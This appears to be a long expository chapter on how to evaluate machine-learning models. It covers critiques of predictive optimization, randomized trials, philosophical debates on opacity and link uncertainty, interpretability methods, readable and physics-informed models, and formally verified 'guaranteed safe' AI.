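*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that institutions should by default not use predictive optimization, the common practice of using machine learning to predict an individual's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. Courts do this when they detain defendants whom a model predicts will reoffend, and companies do it when they reject applicants whom a model predicts will perform badly. The researchers reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight of the most consequential.

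The first objection is that a good prediction does not show which intervention will work. A model may correctly predict that two students will drop out, but extra tuition might keep the one who is struggling and not the one who is moving to another city. The other objections concern bad proxies, shifts in the data, the limited predictability of people's lives, unequal performance between groups, the difficulty of contesting a decision, and incentives to game the system. An American proposal to allocate kidneys by how long patients would live after a transplant illustrates the last of these. It was rejected partly because it would have given people with kidney disease less reason to protect the kidneys they had, since patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to receive a transplant.

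Wang and colleagues found evidence of all seven problems in all eight systems. For more than half of the pairings of problem and system, the evidence was only partial or circumstantial, which they attribute partly to how little developers publish. They conclude that such systems are presumptively illegitimate, so a developer should have to show that its system avoids these problems before anyone uses it. This presumption matters less when a system is used to choose a travel advertisement than when it is used to decide whether to jail someone.

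Two earlier arguments support using prediction. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued that many decisions need only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, because the umbrella does not affect the weather and its benefit is obvious. Wang and colleagues reply that few social decisions are like this, and that they found none in their analysis. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang compared prediction with the rules officials would otherwise use, such as giving priority to veterans or to households below an income limit. Those rules are often crude, and officials rarely test whether they achieve their goals. Wang and colleagues accept much of this criticism, but think that officials could test their rules too, and that a simple points formula can often match a complex model.

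The comparison with rules matters because some of the seven problems also affect human decisions. A judge who relies on intuition also makes predictions, and these may be no easier to challenge than a model's. So showing that a predictive system is flawed does not prove that an institution would do better without it. Wang and colleagues say a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harm. For scarce college places, they suggest choosing at random among all applicants who meet a minimum standard.

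In 2025, the four researchers joined a larger group, including Zhang, that proposed treating predictive systems as policy interventions. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) ask evaluators to compare what happens to people when an institution adopts a system with what would have happened under alternatives such as rules, human judgement, or spending the same money on more places or staff.

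The results they cite are mixed. In a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, using data to advise students raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The students received more advice as well as better-targeted advice, so the trial does not show how much the predictions contributed. An observational study of Wisconsin's dropout warning system suggested that it had little or no effect. In another trial, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended the most effective programme for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers mostly ignored it, which a test of the tool's accuracy could not have revealed.

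### Testing the decisions

The most direct test is a randomized trial that compares what happens to people with and without the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomized trial, in which researchers give the model to randomly chosen doctors and withhold it from others. Randomizing doctors instead of patients makes sense because a doctor who learns from the model's scores may start to treat every patient differently. The researchers should compare all the patients in the two groups, including those the model never flagged, because staff who respond to alerts may have less time for other patients.

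Such a trial needs more patients than one that randomizes individuals, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results. If 20 doctors each treat 50 patients, and the results of any two patients of the same doctor have a correlation of 0.02, then the 1,000 patients provide only as much information as

1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.02) ≈ 505

independent ones. Comparing results before and after a hospital adopts a model is cheaper, but other changes during the same period could explain any difference.

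A staged release limits the harm while the evaluator collects evidence. A hospital can first run the model silently, as Mass General Brigham did with Epic's sepsis model, to check its predictions without affecting anyone. It can then introduce the model ward by ward in a random order and compare the wards using it with those still waiting during the same weeks. The house-buying company could start with 100 purchases. If resale prices vary around a house's true value with a standard deviation of 10 percent, the average overpayment on 100 houses would have a standard error of about 1 percent, so the company would almost certainly notice an average overpayment of 4 percent. A fall in the whole market would produce the same result, so the company should also track the sale prices of houses whose owners refused its offers.

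An evaluator can sometimes estimate the results of a new policy from old decisions. Suppose a clinic telephoned a random half of 1,000 patients after they went home, and now wants to telephone only those over 70. The evaluator keeps the patients over 70 who received a call and the others who did not, about 500 people. They received what the new policy would have given them, and chance selected them, so their results are a fair estimate of the policy's results. If some patients had been more likely than others to get a call, the evaluator would weight each result by one divided by the probability of the decision the patient received. This method cannot work when the new policy calls for a decision that had zero probability under the old one, such as sending asthmatics home in the invented pneumonia example.

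To test a system that plans, the evaluator should let the system choose a plan, run that plan where failure would do little harm, and compare the predicted reward with the reward earned. Testing the model on random plans would miss the errors that made the chosen plan look attractive. Repeating the comparison for plans of 5, 10 and 50 steps would show how far ahead the system can plan before its predictions stop being useful.

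## Why adequacy is hard to verify when the model cannot be read

An engineer who doubts a robot's plans can run plans of different lengths and see where they fail. If the engineer could also read the robot's model, they might find the mistake without running anything. Nobody can yet read a large neural network this way. Philosophers disagree about how much that matters. Researchers have developed several methods for looking inside networks, with mixed results.

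### Secrecy and opacity

Suppose a company sells hospitals a sepsis score calculated with a three-line formula that it refuses to reveal. The hospitals can't read the model, but the company can, so a contract or court order requiring disclosure would solve the problem. Another company might publish every parameter of a neural network without knowing how the network reaches its answers. Disclosure can't solve this second problem, called opacity, in which people cannot follow how a model gets from input to output.

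In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel discusses systems that baffle even the skilled people who build and use them. She sets aside cases where a system is hard to understand because it is secret or because the reader lacks the training.

Every step in a published network is arithmetic that anyone could carry out. At one parameter a second, a person could read Freeborn's network of roughly 700 parameters in 12 minutes, but the largest of the taxi networks, with 1.5 billion, would take about 48 years. The parameters of a deep network are also hard to interpret individually. Kieval points out in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that even a very large linear model can be interpretable, because each parameter gives the effect on the output of changing one feature while the others stay the same. In a deep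 network, each layer transforms the previous layer's results, and a single artificial neuron may respond to a mixture of unrelated features, so a reader who learns that one parameter is 0.3 learns nothing about patients from it.

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency, and a system can have any of them without the others. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, for instance that it calculates factorials (for 4, this is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, which can be written in several ways. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data it used. If a hospital's computer sends temperatures in Fahrenheit to a program that expects Celsius, someone could understand the algorithm and the code and still not know why last night's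 scores were wrong.

People can lose functional transparency even when they wrote the program themselves, as climate models show. Modellers join many smaller models and add local fixes that make the combined program run but have no theoretical justification. They can read each fix, but they may no longer know exactly what algorithm the whole program carries out. In machine learning, developers usually know the algorithm that trains the model but not the one the model has learned.

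"Opacity" can therefore mean several things. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, adds that people apply the word to either a computation or the model behind it, and to either a system or its users' situation. An evaluator who calls a system a black box should say which information is missing, because a log of last night's inputs may be easy to get even when nobody can describe the learned algorithm.

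### What opacity takes away

Parker describes four kinds of evidence for a model's adequacy, which come from its construction, its components, direct tests and indirect tests. Her account implies that the first two are weaker when the model cannot be read, so an evaluator has to rely mainly on tests of behaviour.

An evaluator who cannot read a neural network can still find out what its inputs are, where its training data came from and which measure of error the developers chose. That may be enough to reject the network, for example if it lacks an input that the task requires. But a scientist who rejects a climate model because of its slab ocean knows how the model's equations represent the ocean. A learned weather model may have no equation for the ocean. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, argue that building a machine-learning model is mostly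 indifferent to the theory of the field in which scientists use it. If so, knowing how developers built a network for X-rays reveals little about how it represents lungs.

Being unable to read a model limits the evidence from its components even more. Evaluators could compare the Rhine model's water-distribution component with recorded lake levels. But the seventh layer of a neural network doesn't correspond to any particular part of the world, so evaluators have no correct value to compare it with. They can still test parts of the wider system that do have a correct value, such as the weather forecast that the wind-farm model receives.

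Reading a model can support claims about every possible input, whereas a test covers only a sample. Suppose a formula gives 2 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight, up to a maximum of 150 milligrams. A pharmacist can see from the formula that no patient will receive more than 150 milligrams. If a neural network also stays below that limit for 10,000 test patients, the 3/n bound shows that it probably exceeds the limit for fewer than 3 in 10,000 similar patients. The bound does not cover patients unlike those in the test, or a mistyped weight of 7,000 kilograms. Testing every input is not feasible, since even black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels allow 2⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs, or about 10²³⁶.

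Some systems also destroy the evidence that a test of behaviour would need. Creel describes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider who were considering using deep learning to decide which particle collisions to keep. The detector registers 600 million collisions a second, and the software discards all but about 100. If it discards an interesting one, nobody can examine it later. Some of the physicists called the change "a nightmare" because they wanted to check the algorithm itself.

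A readable model can be inadequate, as Robodebt's simple formula was. Readability gives an evaluator more ways to find faults, but someone still has to compare the model with the world.

### Sullivan's argument

The philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, thinks that opacity gets too much of the blame. She asks whether scientists can understand something in the world by using a model that they don't fully understand, and her answer is yes. Her argument has four premises:

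1. Understanding how a model works is different from understanding the phenomenon it is about.
2. People can understand a phenomenon through a model without knowing how the model carries out each step, as long as they know in general terms what it does.
3. Developers know this much about deep neural networks.
4. Some networks that are equally opaque give very different amounts of understanding, and the difference matches how much evidence connects each one to its phenomenon.

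She concludes that what mainly prevents understanding is missing evidence for the connection between the model and the phenomenon, which she calls link uncertainty.

Her main example for the first two premises is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, published in 1971, which is much simpler than a neural network. Schelling worked it out with two types of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70 percent of its neighbours are of the other type. After several rounds, the coins separate into blocks of the same type, even though a coin can be in the minority without having to move. People can learn from the model without following each coin's movements or knowing which programming language a later version used.

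But the checkerboard shows only that mild preferences could segregate a city, which Sullivan calls a how-possibly explanation. Explaining why real cities are segregated requires evidence that people do move for this reason, and a closer study of the coins would not have provided it. Researchers published limited evidence for this only about twenty years later.

On the third premise, Sullivan points out that developers choose a network's architecture, know how the training algorithm works, and test the result on new data. They can also use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. She accepts that if people knew only a model's inputs and outputs, they could learn very little from it.

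The fourth premise rests on three networks. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Doctors know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to melanoma, so the link between the network and the disease is fairly strong. However, the developers trained the network mainly on images of white skin, and it is unreliable on other skin.

The second network, Deep Patient, predicts 78 diseases from medical records. Its developers at Mount Sinai trained it on about 700,000 patients, tested it on 76,214 and reported 15 percent better predictive accuracy. One of them, Joel Dudley, said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". The network had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes. The developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test doesn't distinguish people who will develop the disease.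 This suggests that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests, so it is much less clear what its predictions reveal about disease.

The third network guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs of each person, it reached an AUROC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. The researchers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and the shape of the face. However, they acknowledged that the network also used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones. Sullivan concludes that, despite its high score, the network gives no understanding of why orientation differs.

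Sullivan's question is harder than the one many evaluators face. A clinic choosing which patients to screen may need only accurate predictions, which it can test directly. Link uncertainty matters more when people use the model to explain a disease, choose a treatment or predict for patients unlike those it was tested on.

### Can the link be checked without reading the model?

In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan notes that other philosophers, including Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart, disagree with her about opacity. One difficulty is that the three networks are equally opaque, so comparing them can show that link uncertainty matters but not that opacity doesn't.

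The third premise is also open to doubt. Sullivan compares not knowing how a network works with not knowing how a climate model's code calculates a factorial. But a modeller who doesn't know the code still knows what a factorial is and could check any answer by hand. Nobody can write a comparable rule for recognising melanoma, or even a handwritten 7, which is why developers train networks for these tasks.

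Knowing how developers trained a network does not fully explain its success. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels on sets of training images, so that there was nothing general to learn. The networks still fitted the shuffled labels, apparently by memorising them. Since the same kind of network and training can produce either memorisation or a useful general rule, developers can't tell which they have from the training procedure alone. They can find out by testing the network on examples held out of training, but only for cases like those in the test.

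Evaluators sometimes discover that a model's link to the world is bad by reading the model. Researchers on the pneumonia project noticed the asthma pattern because one of their models consisted of readable rules. Opacity therefore adds to uncertainty about the link, because people who don't know which features a network uses don't know which connections to the world to check.

Michael Tamir and Elay Shech made a similar point. They agree that some details of a model don't matter, just as the color of the ink on a map doesn't matter. But the way a map connects places does matter, and they think people should not dismiss features of this kind as implementation details. Sullivan replies in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* that what is relevant depends on what someone wants to understand. A subway passenger needs a map that connects the stations correctly, but it doesn't matter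 to the passenger how a computer calculated the connections. She accepts that the importance a network gives to different features can be relevant to reducing link uncertainty. This narrows the disagreement, since both sides can ask which facts about the inside of a model an evaluator needs in a particular case.

Tamir and Shech also distinguish two kinds of link uncertainty. People may be unsure whether the data and the model properly represent the target, or whether the model is empirically connected to it. Sullivan thinks this distinction is useful. The pneumonia networks, for example, were empirically connected to real patients, but they represented the risk under existing treatment rather than the risk at home.

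Tamir and Shech disagree with Sullivan about what a learned model represents. Tamir and Shech propose that its target is the set of relationships among features in the data, and that it shouldn't be expected to explain why a feature is predictive. Sullivan thinks this confuses a means with an end, since scientists use relationships in data to form hypotheses about the world, which they then test in other ways. It is safer for an evaluator to assume that a model describes only its data until someone provides evidence that the pattern extends further.

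Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that Sullivan has misidentified what people don't know about learned models. Schelling's checkerboard had no data behind it, so its connection to real cities was in doubt, but a learned model is based on data from its target. Jensen thinks people instead don't know the causal mechanism behind the relationships the model has found, and she calls this mechanism uncertainty. She therefore compares learned models to phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without explaining it. Kepler's ellipses are an example.

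An astronomer can use Kepler's ellipses to point a telescope without knowing about gravity, and a clinic can use a well-tested prediction to schedule screening without knowing what causes the disease. But a doctor who wants to prevent the disease needs to know the mechanism, and more accurate predictions may not reveal it. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that in the high-dimensional data where machine learning does best, many incompatible mechanisms typically produce almost the same observed relationships. Jensen may still overstate the strength of the link itself, because the third network's data are photographs that people chose to post on dating websites, which connect it only weakly to the biology of faces.

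### Toy models and representation

In her later paper, Sullivan addresses the more basic worry that a neural network may not represent its target at all, since its operations on long lists of numbers look nothing like a disease or a storm. She replies that scientists already learn from models that barely resemble their targets. Schelling's checkerboard, for example, has no rents, removal costs or racist institutions. She proposes that learned models used in science function as highly idealized toy models of this kind, even though they are far more complicated than the checkerboard.

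She relies partly on the philosopher James Nguyen's view that a model represents its target if it comes with a key that turns facts about the model into true claims about the target. A photograph with inverted colours looks less like its subject than an ordinary photograph does, but someone who knows about the inversion can draw the same conclusions from either. Similarly, the melanoma network receives images that software has shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, but it can still represent moles if people know how to translate its results. To do that, someone has to work out which features the network uses, and then how those features relate to real moles.

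Sullivan therefore suggests asking whether a model's idealizations fail, rather than how closely the model resembles its target. This fits the idea of adequacy for purpose, because a distortion that is harmless in one use may be serious in another. But she says she cannot yet explain when an idealization fails. Her view also makes the first step of the translation essential, and people may be unable to take that step if the network is opaque.

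Kieval doubts that the comparison with toy models works. Scientists who use a toy model reason about its parts, taking a coin to stand for a household and an empty square for a vacant house. Users of a typical deep network calculate an output and draw a conclusion from it without interpreting the network's parts. He draws on a theory by Kareem Khalifa, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord, in which a model represents its target only if scientists have justified the inferences they draw from it in five ways. One is characterization, which means interpreting the model's elements using what people know about the target. Kieval finds that generic networks lack characterization, because developers apply them to a problem with little regard for its theory.

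He considers dropping the requirement, so that anything people can draw conclusions from would count as a representation, but worries that the word would then mean very little. He thinks a network can qualify if its developers use theory to restrict what it can learn. For instance, AlphaFold2 pushes its estimated distances between the parts of a protein to obey the triangle inequality, the rule that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together. This gives scientists some reason to think what the network has learned follows the structure of real proteins, even though they can't read it.

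Even if Kieval is right, generic networks may still be adequate. A wind-farm model might fail every philosophical test of representation and still forecast power to within 30 megawatts. His argument concerns what people may infer beyond what they have tested. Rowbottom and colleagues concluded from AlphaFold2's success that it represents critical aspects of proteins. On Kieval's view, the same success would support that conclusion less strongly if the network had no protein theory built into it.

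### Trust without insight

People often rely on processes they can't follow. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend this practice for computer simulations. They start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, on which a process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know everything relevant to justifying its results. It is essentially opaque if human limits make that knowledge impossible. Most large simulations are essentially opaque, because nobody could check every step in a lifetime. A sceptic might conclude that nobody is justified in believing the results.

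Durán and Formanek reject that conclusion. In their view, which they call computational reliabilism, a person can be justified in believing a result because a reliable process produced it, even if they can't inspect the process. They identify four sources of evidence for reliability:

- verification and validation, which check the calculation and compare its results with the target
- robustness analysis, which looks at whether results survive changes in the model or its assumptions
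- the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge

They developed this account for simulations but think much of it extends to other uses of computers, provided that suitable methods exist for establishing reliability. This position is attractive for learned models. Creel reports that doctors distrust some diagnostic systems because they give no explanation, even where the systems have been shown to reduce errors. If a system has made fewer errors than doctors over thousands of similar cases, refusing to use it because nobody can explain it could harm patients.

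It can be hard to tell whether past cases are like the present one. A process is reliable only over a certain range of cases, so a good record in one hospital may not carry over to another. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when they share training data. Several AI weather models agreed with one another and still made mistakes on the same extreme events. For the discarded particle collisions, there may be no record of errors at all. Creel argues that transparency is especially valuable in such cases, because people who can examine how a program works may find faults they can't detect from its results.

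High reliability may also not be enough when a single error is serious. Suppose police use face-recognition software that identifies the right person in 99.99 percent of searches. In a million searches, it will identify the wrong person 100 times. The software is reliable by most standards, and a detective may reasonably believe its next result, but that belief doesn't justify an arrest without other evidence. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* makes the related point that people responsible for using a system can't simply assume its results are correct, since an error could have significant moral and legal consequences.

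### Looking inside

Researchers use several methods to recover some of what opacity hides. One is the probe, the kind of small classifier that recovered Othello boards from a network's internal numbers. The scanner example shows how a probe can mislead. At the first hospital, the scanner's mark was right in 95 percent of cases and the shadow on the lung in 85 percent, with independent errors. Suppose a network's internal numbers record the mark and contain nothing else about the shadow. A probe trained there to report the shadow would still be right whenever the mark and the shadow agree, which happens with probability

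0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.815

An accuracy of 81.5 percent is weak evidence that the network has learned the clinical sign, because the same probe would be right only half the time at the other hospitals, where the mark is unrelated to illness. An evaluator should therefore test a probe on cases where the feature is present without its likely stand-ins, and on cases where a stand-in is present without the feature.

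Even when a feature is present, the network may not use it properly. Researchers could recover the taxi's intersection from all three route-finding networks, yet two of them performed badly when given detours. To test for this problem, the Othello researchers also changed the network's internal representation of the board and checked whether its moves changed to match.

Feature attribution assigns each part of an input some responsibility for the output. One kind of saliency map does this by calculating, for each pixel xᵢ, how steeply the output f changes as that pixel changes:

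sᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Such maps can reveal shortcuts. Sullivan mentions a classifier that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. But the slope describes only small changes to one image. Suppose a network's risk score is x₁ + x₂, capped at 1, and a patient has two warning signs, so both inputs are 1. A small change in either input leaves the score at 1, so both slopes are zero. Neither sign appears to matter on the map, although removing both would reduce the score from 1 to 0.

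In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test they replaced the trained parameters with random ones, and in another they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. A map that shows the basis for a trained network's answers should change substantially in both tests. Some widely used methods failed, producing similar maps whether or not the network had learned anything useful. Other methods passed, and newer ones may do better. An evaluator can repeat the tests on whichever method they plan to use. Passing shows that a method's maps depend on the trained network, but the maps may still be wrong about the basis for its answers.

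In circuit analysis, researchers look for a small part of a network, called a circuit, that produces some behaviour. They can remove everything else and check whether the circuit still gives the same outputs. They can also use activation patching, in which they replace some internal numbers with those from a different input and observe the effect. These experiments test causes directly, but several different circuits may pass them.

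Suppose another network at the first hospital has one unit that detects the mark and one that detects the shadow, and it diagnoses illness if either is active. One researcher keeps only the mark unit, and a second keeps only the shadow unit. The outputs of the first circuit differ from the whole network's only when the shadow appears without the mark. If half the patients are ill, this happens with probability

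0.5 × (0.05 × 0.85) + 0.5 × (0.95 × 0.15) ≈ 0.09

The second circuit differs from the network when the mark appears without the shadow, which is equally likely. Each circuit therefore matches the network on about 91 percent of images. One researcher could report that the network relies on a shortcut, and the other that it relies on a clinical sign. Both would be wrong about the whole network despite having good evidence. They could resolve the disagreement by examining the images that contain only the mark or only the shadow.

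Vafa and colleagues, for example, found five force laws for one orbit network. Any one of them might have passed for an explanation of the network if the researchers had used only one sample of solar systems. When researchers offer a neat account of how a network works, an evaluator should ask which other accounts they tried to rule out and on which inputs the accounts would differ.

Looking inside a network gives the strongest evidence when it reveals a fault. If researchers switch off the unit that detects the scanner's mark and many diagnoses reverse, the network depends on a shortcut, however well it scores at the first hospital. The evaluator can confirm this by erasing the mark from the images. A search that finds no shortcut is weaker evidence, because researchers look for features they have thought of, and a network may encode others in ways their methods miss.

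Inspecting a model's internals cannot establish that its variables match the world. Kieval notes that probes and activation patching mainly explain the model's own activity, which may not be a sound basis for explaining the part of the world the model represents. Inspecting the software that selected patients for extra care could have confirmed that it estimated costs, but could not have shown that cost was a poor measure of need. Similarly, if an inspection showed that a network like Deep Patient relied on how often doctors had tested each patient, a hospital would still have to check its own records to see whether frequent testing is associated with disease there.

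## Building models that are easier to check

Looking inside a finished network is slow and often inconclusive. Developers can sometimes avoid this problem by choosing a model that people can read, building known physical laws into a learned model, or proving mathematically that an unreadable system will stay within certain limits. Each option takes more effort or gives up some accuracy or usefulness, and each leaves some assumptions unchecked.

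### Readable models

Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that institutions should make high-stakes decisions with models that are interpretable from the start. An explanation of a black box is usually a second, simpler model that approximates it. If the two agree on 90 percent of cases, the explanation is wrong about the other 10 percent, and a doctor can't tell whether her patient is in that 10 percent. A simpler model that agreed on every case could replace the black box.

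The readable model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to pneumonia records shows what becomes checkable. In its basic form, it adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

log[p/(1 − p)] = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here p is the predicted risk of death, b is a constant, and each f is a curve that people can plot for one feature, such as age. If the contribution for asthma is −0.5, having asthma multiplies any patient's predicted odds of death by about 0.61, which turns a 12 percent risk into about 8 percent. A doctor can see this from the plot without testing any patients, and can ask the developers to change it.

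The right value for the asthma term may have to come from outside the hospital's records. If the model also uses prescriptions for inhalers, it may have learned the same pattern from those, so deleting the asthma term would not be enough.

On tabular data, where each column already means something, readable models often lose little accuracy. Caruana and colleagues' model reached an AUROC of 0.86 on the pneumonia records, slightly better than the 0.85 of a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. Rudin gives an example from criminal justice, a list of rules that predicts a new arrest within two years for three groups:

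- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences

She reports that it was about as accurate as COMPAS on records from Florida. Because the rules are visible, a defendant can object to being treated more harshly for being a young man. The rules still predict arrests, though, so they have the same proxy problem as COMPAS.

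Rudin gives a reason to expect such results. When many different models fit a dataset about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. D'Amour and colleagues warned that training may pick a bad model from among the many, but Rudin points out that developers can also search the good ones for a model that people can read. A particular problem may still have no simple model that performs as well. Developers can find out by training both simple and complex models and comparing them on the same held-out cases.

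Images are harder, because a single pixel has no fixed meaning. In 2019 Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues built a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical parts from the training images, such as a particular species' wing. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than similar networks without this step. However, people can see which parts the network matched, but not why it treated them as similar. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that noise too faint to see, or ordinary image compression, could change the matches.

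A readable model can sort written messages by counting words and giving each word a weight. It can't write a discharge summary, so a hospital that wants summaries can't use this kind of readable model.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) recommends readable models and doubts that black boxes are ever necessary for high-stakes decisions. It describes how Google replaced an official air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires. According to Rudin, the model rated dangerously bad air as ideal for outdoor activities. The model was secret as well as hard to read, but comparing its ratings with other measurements was enough to reveal the fault. The case therefore supports direct testing at least as much as it supports readability.

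A small loss of accuracy can still matter. If 500 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and a readable model finds 400 of them while a network finds 420, choosing the readable model means missing 20 more. A hospital would need a strong reason to accept that. One might be that the network's advantage comes from a shortcut, like the scanner's mark, and would disappear elsewhere, but the hospital should test for this instead of assuming it.

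People may also fail to use what they can see of a model. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), asked people to estimate apartment prices in New York with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Readability helps most when a specialist has time to study the model before anyone uses it. Even then, a readable model can be wrong, as Robodebt's formula was.

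### Putting physical laws into a learned model

Meteorologists know the equations for how air moves, but no computer can apply them to every cloud. Traditional models solve the equations on a coarse grid and use approximate formulas for anything smaller than a grid cell. NeuralGCM, which Google researchers and others developed, keeps the equations and replaces the approximate formulas with a neural network.

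*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) describes a model made of a "dynamical core" and a neural network. The core calculates large-scale winds and temperatures under gravity and the Earth's rotation. The network then estimates the effects of smaller processes, such as clouds, in each vertical column of air. The model combines the results, moves forward one time step and repeats the calculation.

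One of the core's equations says how pressure p changes with height z:

∂p/∂z = −ρg

Here ρ is the density of the air and g is gravity. Pressure falls with height at a rate that depends on the weight of the air, so NeuralGCM can't forecast a column in which the pressure and the weight don't match. A purely learned model has no such restriction. NeuralGCM's network also receives information from only one column at a time, which rules out some shortcuts, such as estimating the clouds over Peru from a pattern over Japan.

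The equations don't prevent the network from being wrong about clouds. If it warmed some region by 0.1 degrees too much every hour, or 2.4 degrees a day, the core would carry the extra heat around the globe exactly as the equations require. The equations are also approximations. The pressure equation leaves out vertical acceleration, which is reasonable for columns hundreds of kilometres wide but not for the inside of a thunderstorm.

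A model may need an explicit constraint to preserve even a quantity that physics keeps nearly constant. The average pressure at the Earth's surface reflects the total weight of the atmosphere, which barely changes. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026), which tested NeuralGCM, held this average fixed to make the simulation more stable. An evaluator who hears that a model "obeys physics" should ask which quantities the complete program conserves, including the learned part.

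In *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024), a version of the hybrid model NeuralGCM predicted precipitation substantially better than the European Centre's ensemble, despite running at low resolution. But to get a stable model, the researchers had to train several with different random seeds and keep the most stable. So including known equations had not removed the variation between training runs that D'Amour and colleagues found in ordinary networks. The original NeuralGCM also did not extrapolate to substantially different future climates, as its developers acknowledged. What its network had learned about clouds might not hold in a much warmer world, even though the equations of motion would.

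Building a hybrid takes extra work. *Advancing Seasonal Prediction of Tropical Cyclone Activity* (Zhang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) explains that the whole program has to be differentiable, which means the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in any parameter affects the result. NeuralGCM's developers therefore wrote a new dynamical core with software that makes this possible.

Developers also can't always improve a model by replacing one old formula with a better learned one. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes a version of the atmospheric model ICON-A that uses a learned formula for one process. The formula brought that process closer to observations after researchers recalibrated it together with the model's existing formulas. The parts of a model may have been tuned to one another's errors, as with the wind farm's biased weather forecast.

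### Proving that a system is safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes checking the consequences of an AI system's actions, rather than restricting what a model can compute, as dosing formulas and weather equations do. In this position paper, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that tests alone can't give enough confidence in systems that could cause great harm. They compare the situation with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4 percent.

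The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier may produce a complete proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure, and other people should be able to check the result.

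An invented drug pump shows how the parts fit together. The safety specification says that the concentration of a drug in a patient's blood must never exceed 10 milligrams per litre. The world model says that the body removes at least 20 percent of the drug every hour. A neural network chooses each hourly dose, but a simple device stops any dose from raising the concentration by more than 2 milligrams per litre. If c is the concentration just after one dose, the concentration just after the next is at most

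0.8c + 2

If c is no more than 10, this is no more than 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10. A patient who starts below the limit will therefore never exceed it, however long the treatment lasts. Nobody has to read the neural network, because the proof covers every dose the device allows.

Suppose a patient with failing kidneys removes only 10 percent of the drug every hour. If the network always gives the largest permitted dose, the concentration after n doses is 20 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which passes 10 at the seventh dose and approaches 20. The proof is valid, but it depends on an assumption about patients that is false for this one.

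Dalrymple and colleagues note a similar weakness in real software. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. In one such attack, Rowhammer, a program reads the same part of a memory chip so often that nearby bits change. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents doesn't rule out this attack.

### Allowing for an imperfect world model

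The proposers expect world models to be imperfect and suggest several ways to allow for this. One is to include the uncertainty in the guarantee. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of going wrong at each step, given that it has been right so far, then a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For the pump, an ε of 0.001 per hour would give a probability of at least 97.6 percent over a day but only about 49 percent over 30 days. By the 3/n rule, justifying the figure of 0.001 takes about 3,000 independent hours without an error, so the guarantee still depends on a direct test.

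Designers can also prove that the specification holds across a set of possible worlds. The pump's designers could assume only that patients remove between 10 and 40 percent of the drug every hour. The largest safe dose would then raise the concentration by 1 milligram per litre instead of 2, since 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. This protects the patient with failing kidneys. But in a patient who removes 20 percent an hour, the concentration could never rise above 5. If the drug works only above 6, the new pump would not help that patient, even though it is provably safe.

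*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls a model of this cautious kind a sound overapproximation. For example, it can give a correct upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature instead of predicting the exact value. This also partly answers the worry about missing data, because a limit can hold for every starting condition in a range. But it is hard to find limits that are both true and narrow enough to be useful.

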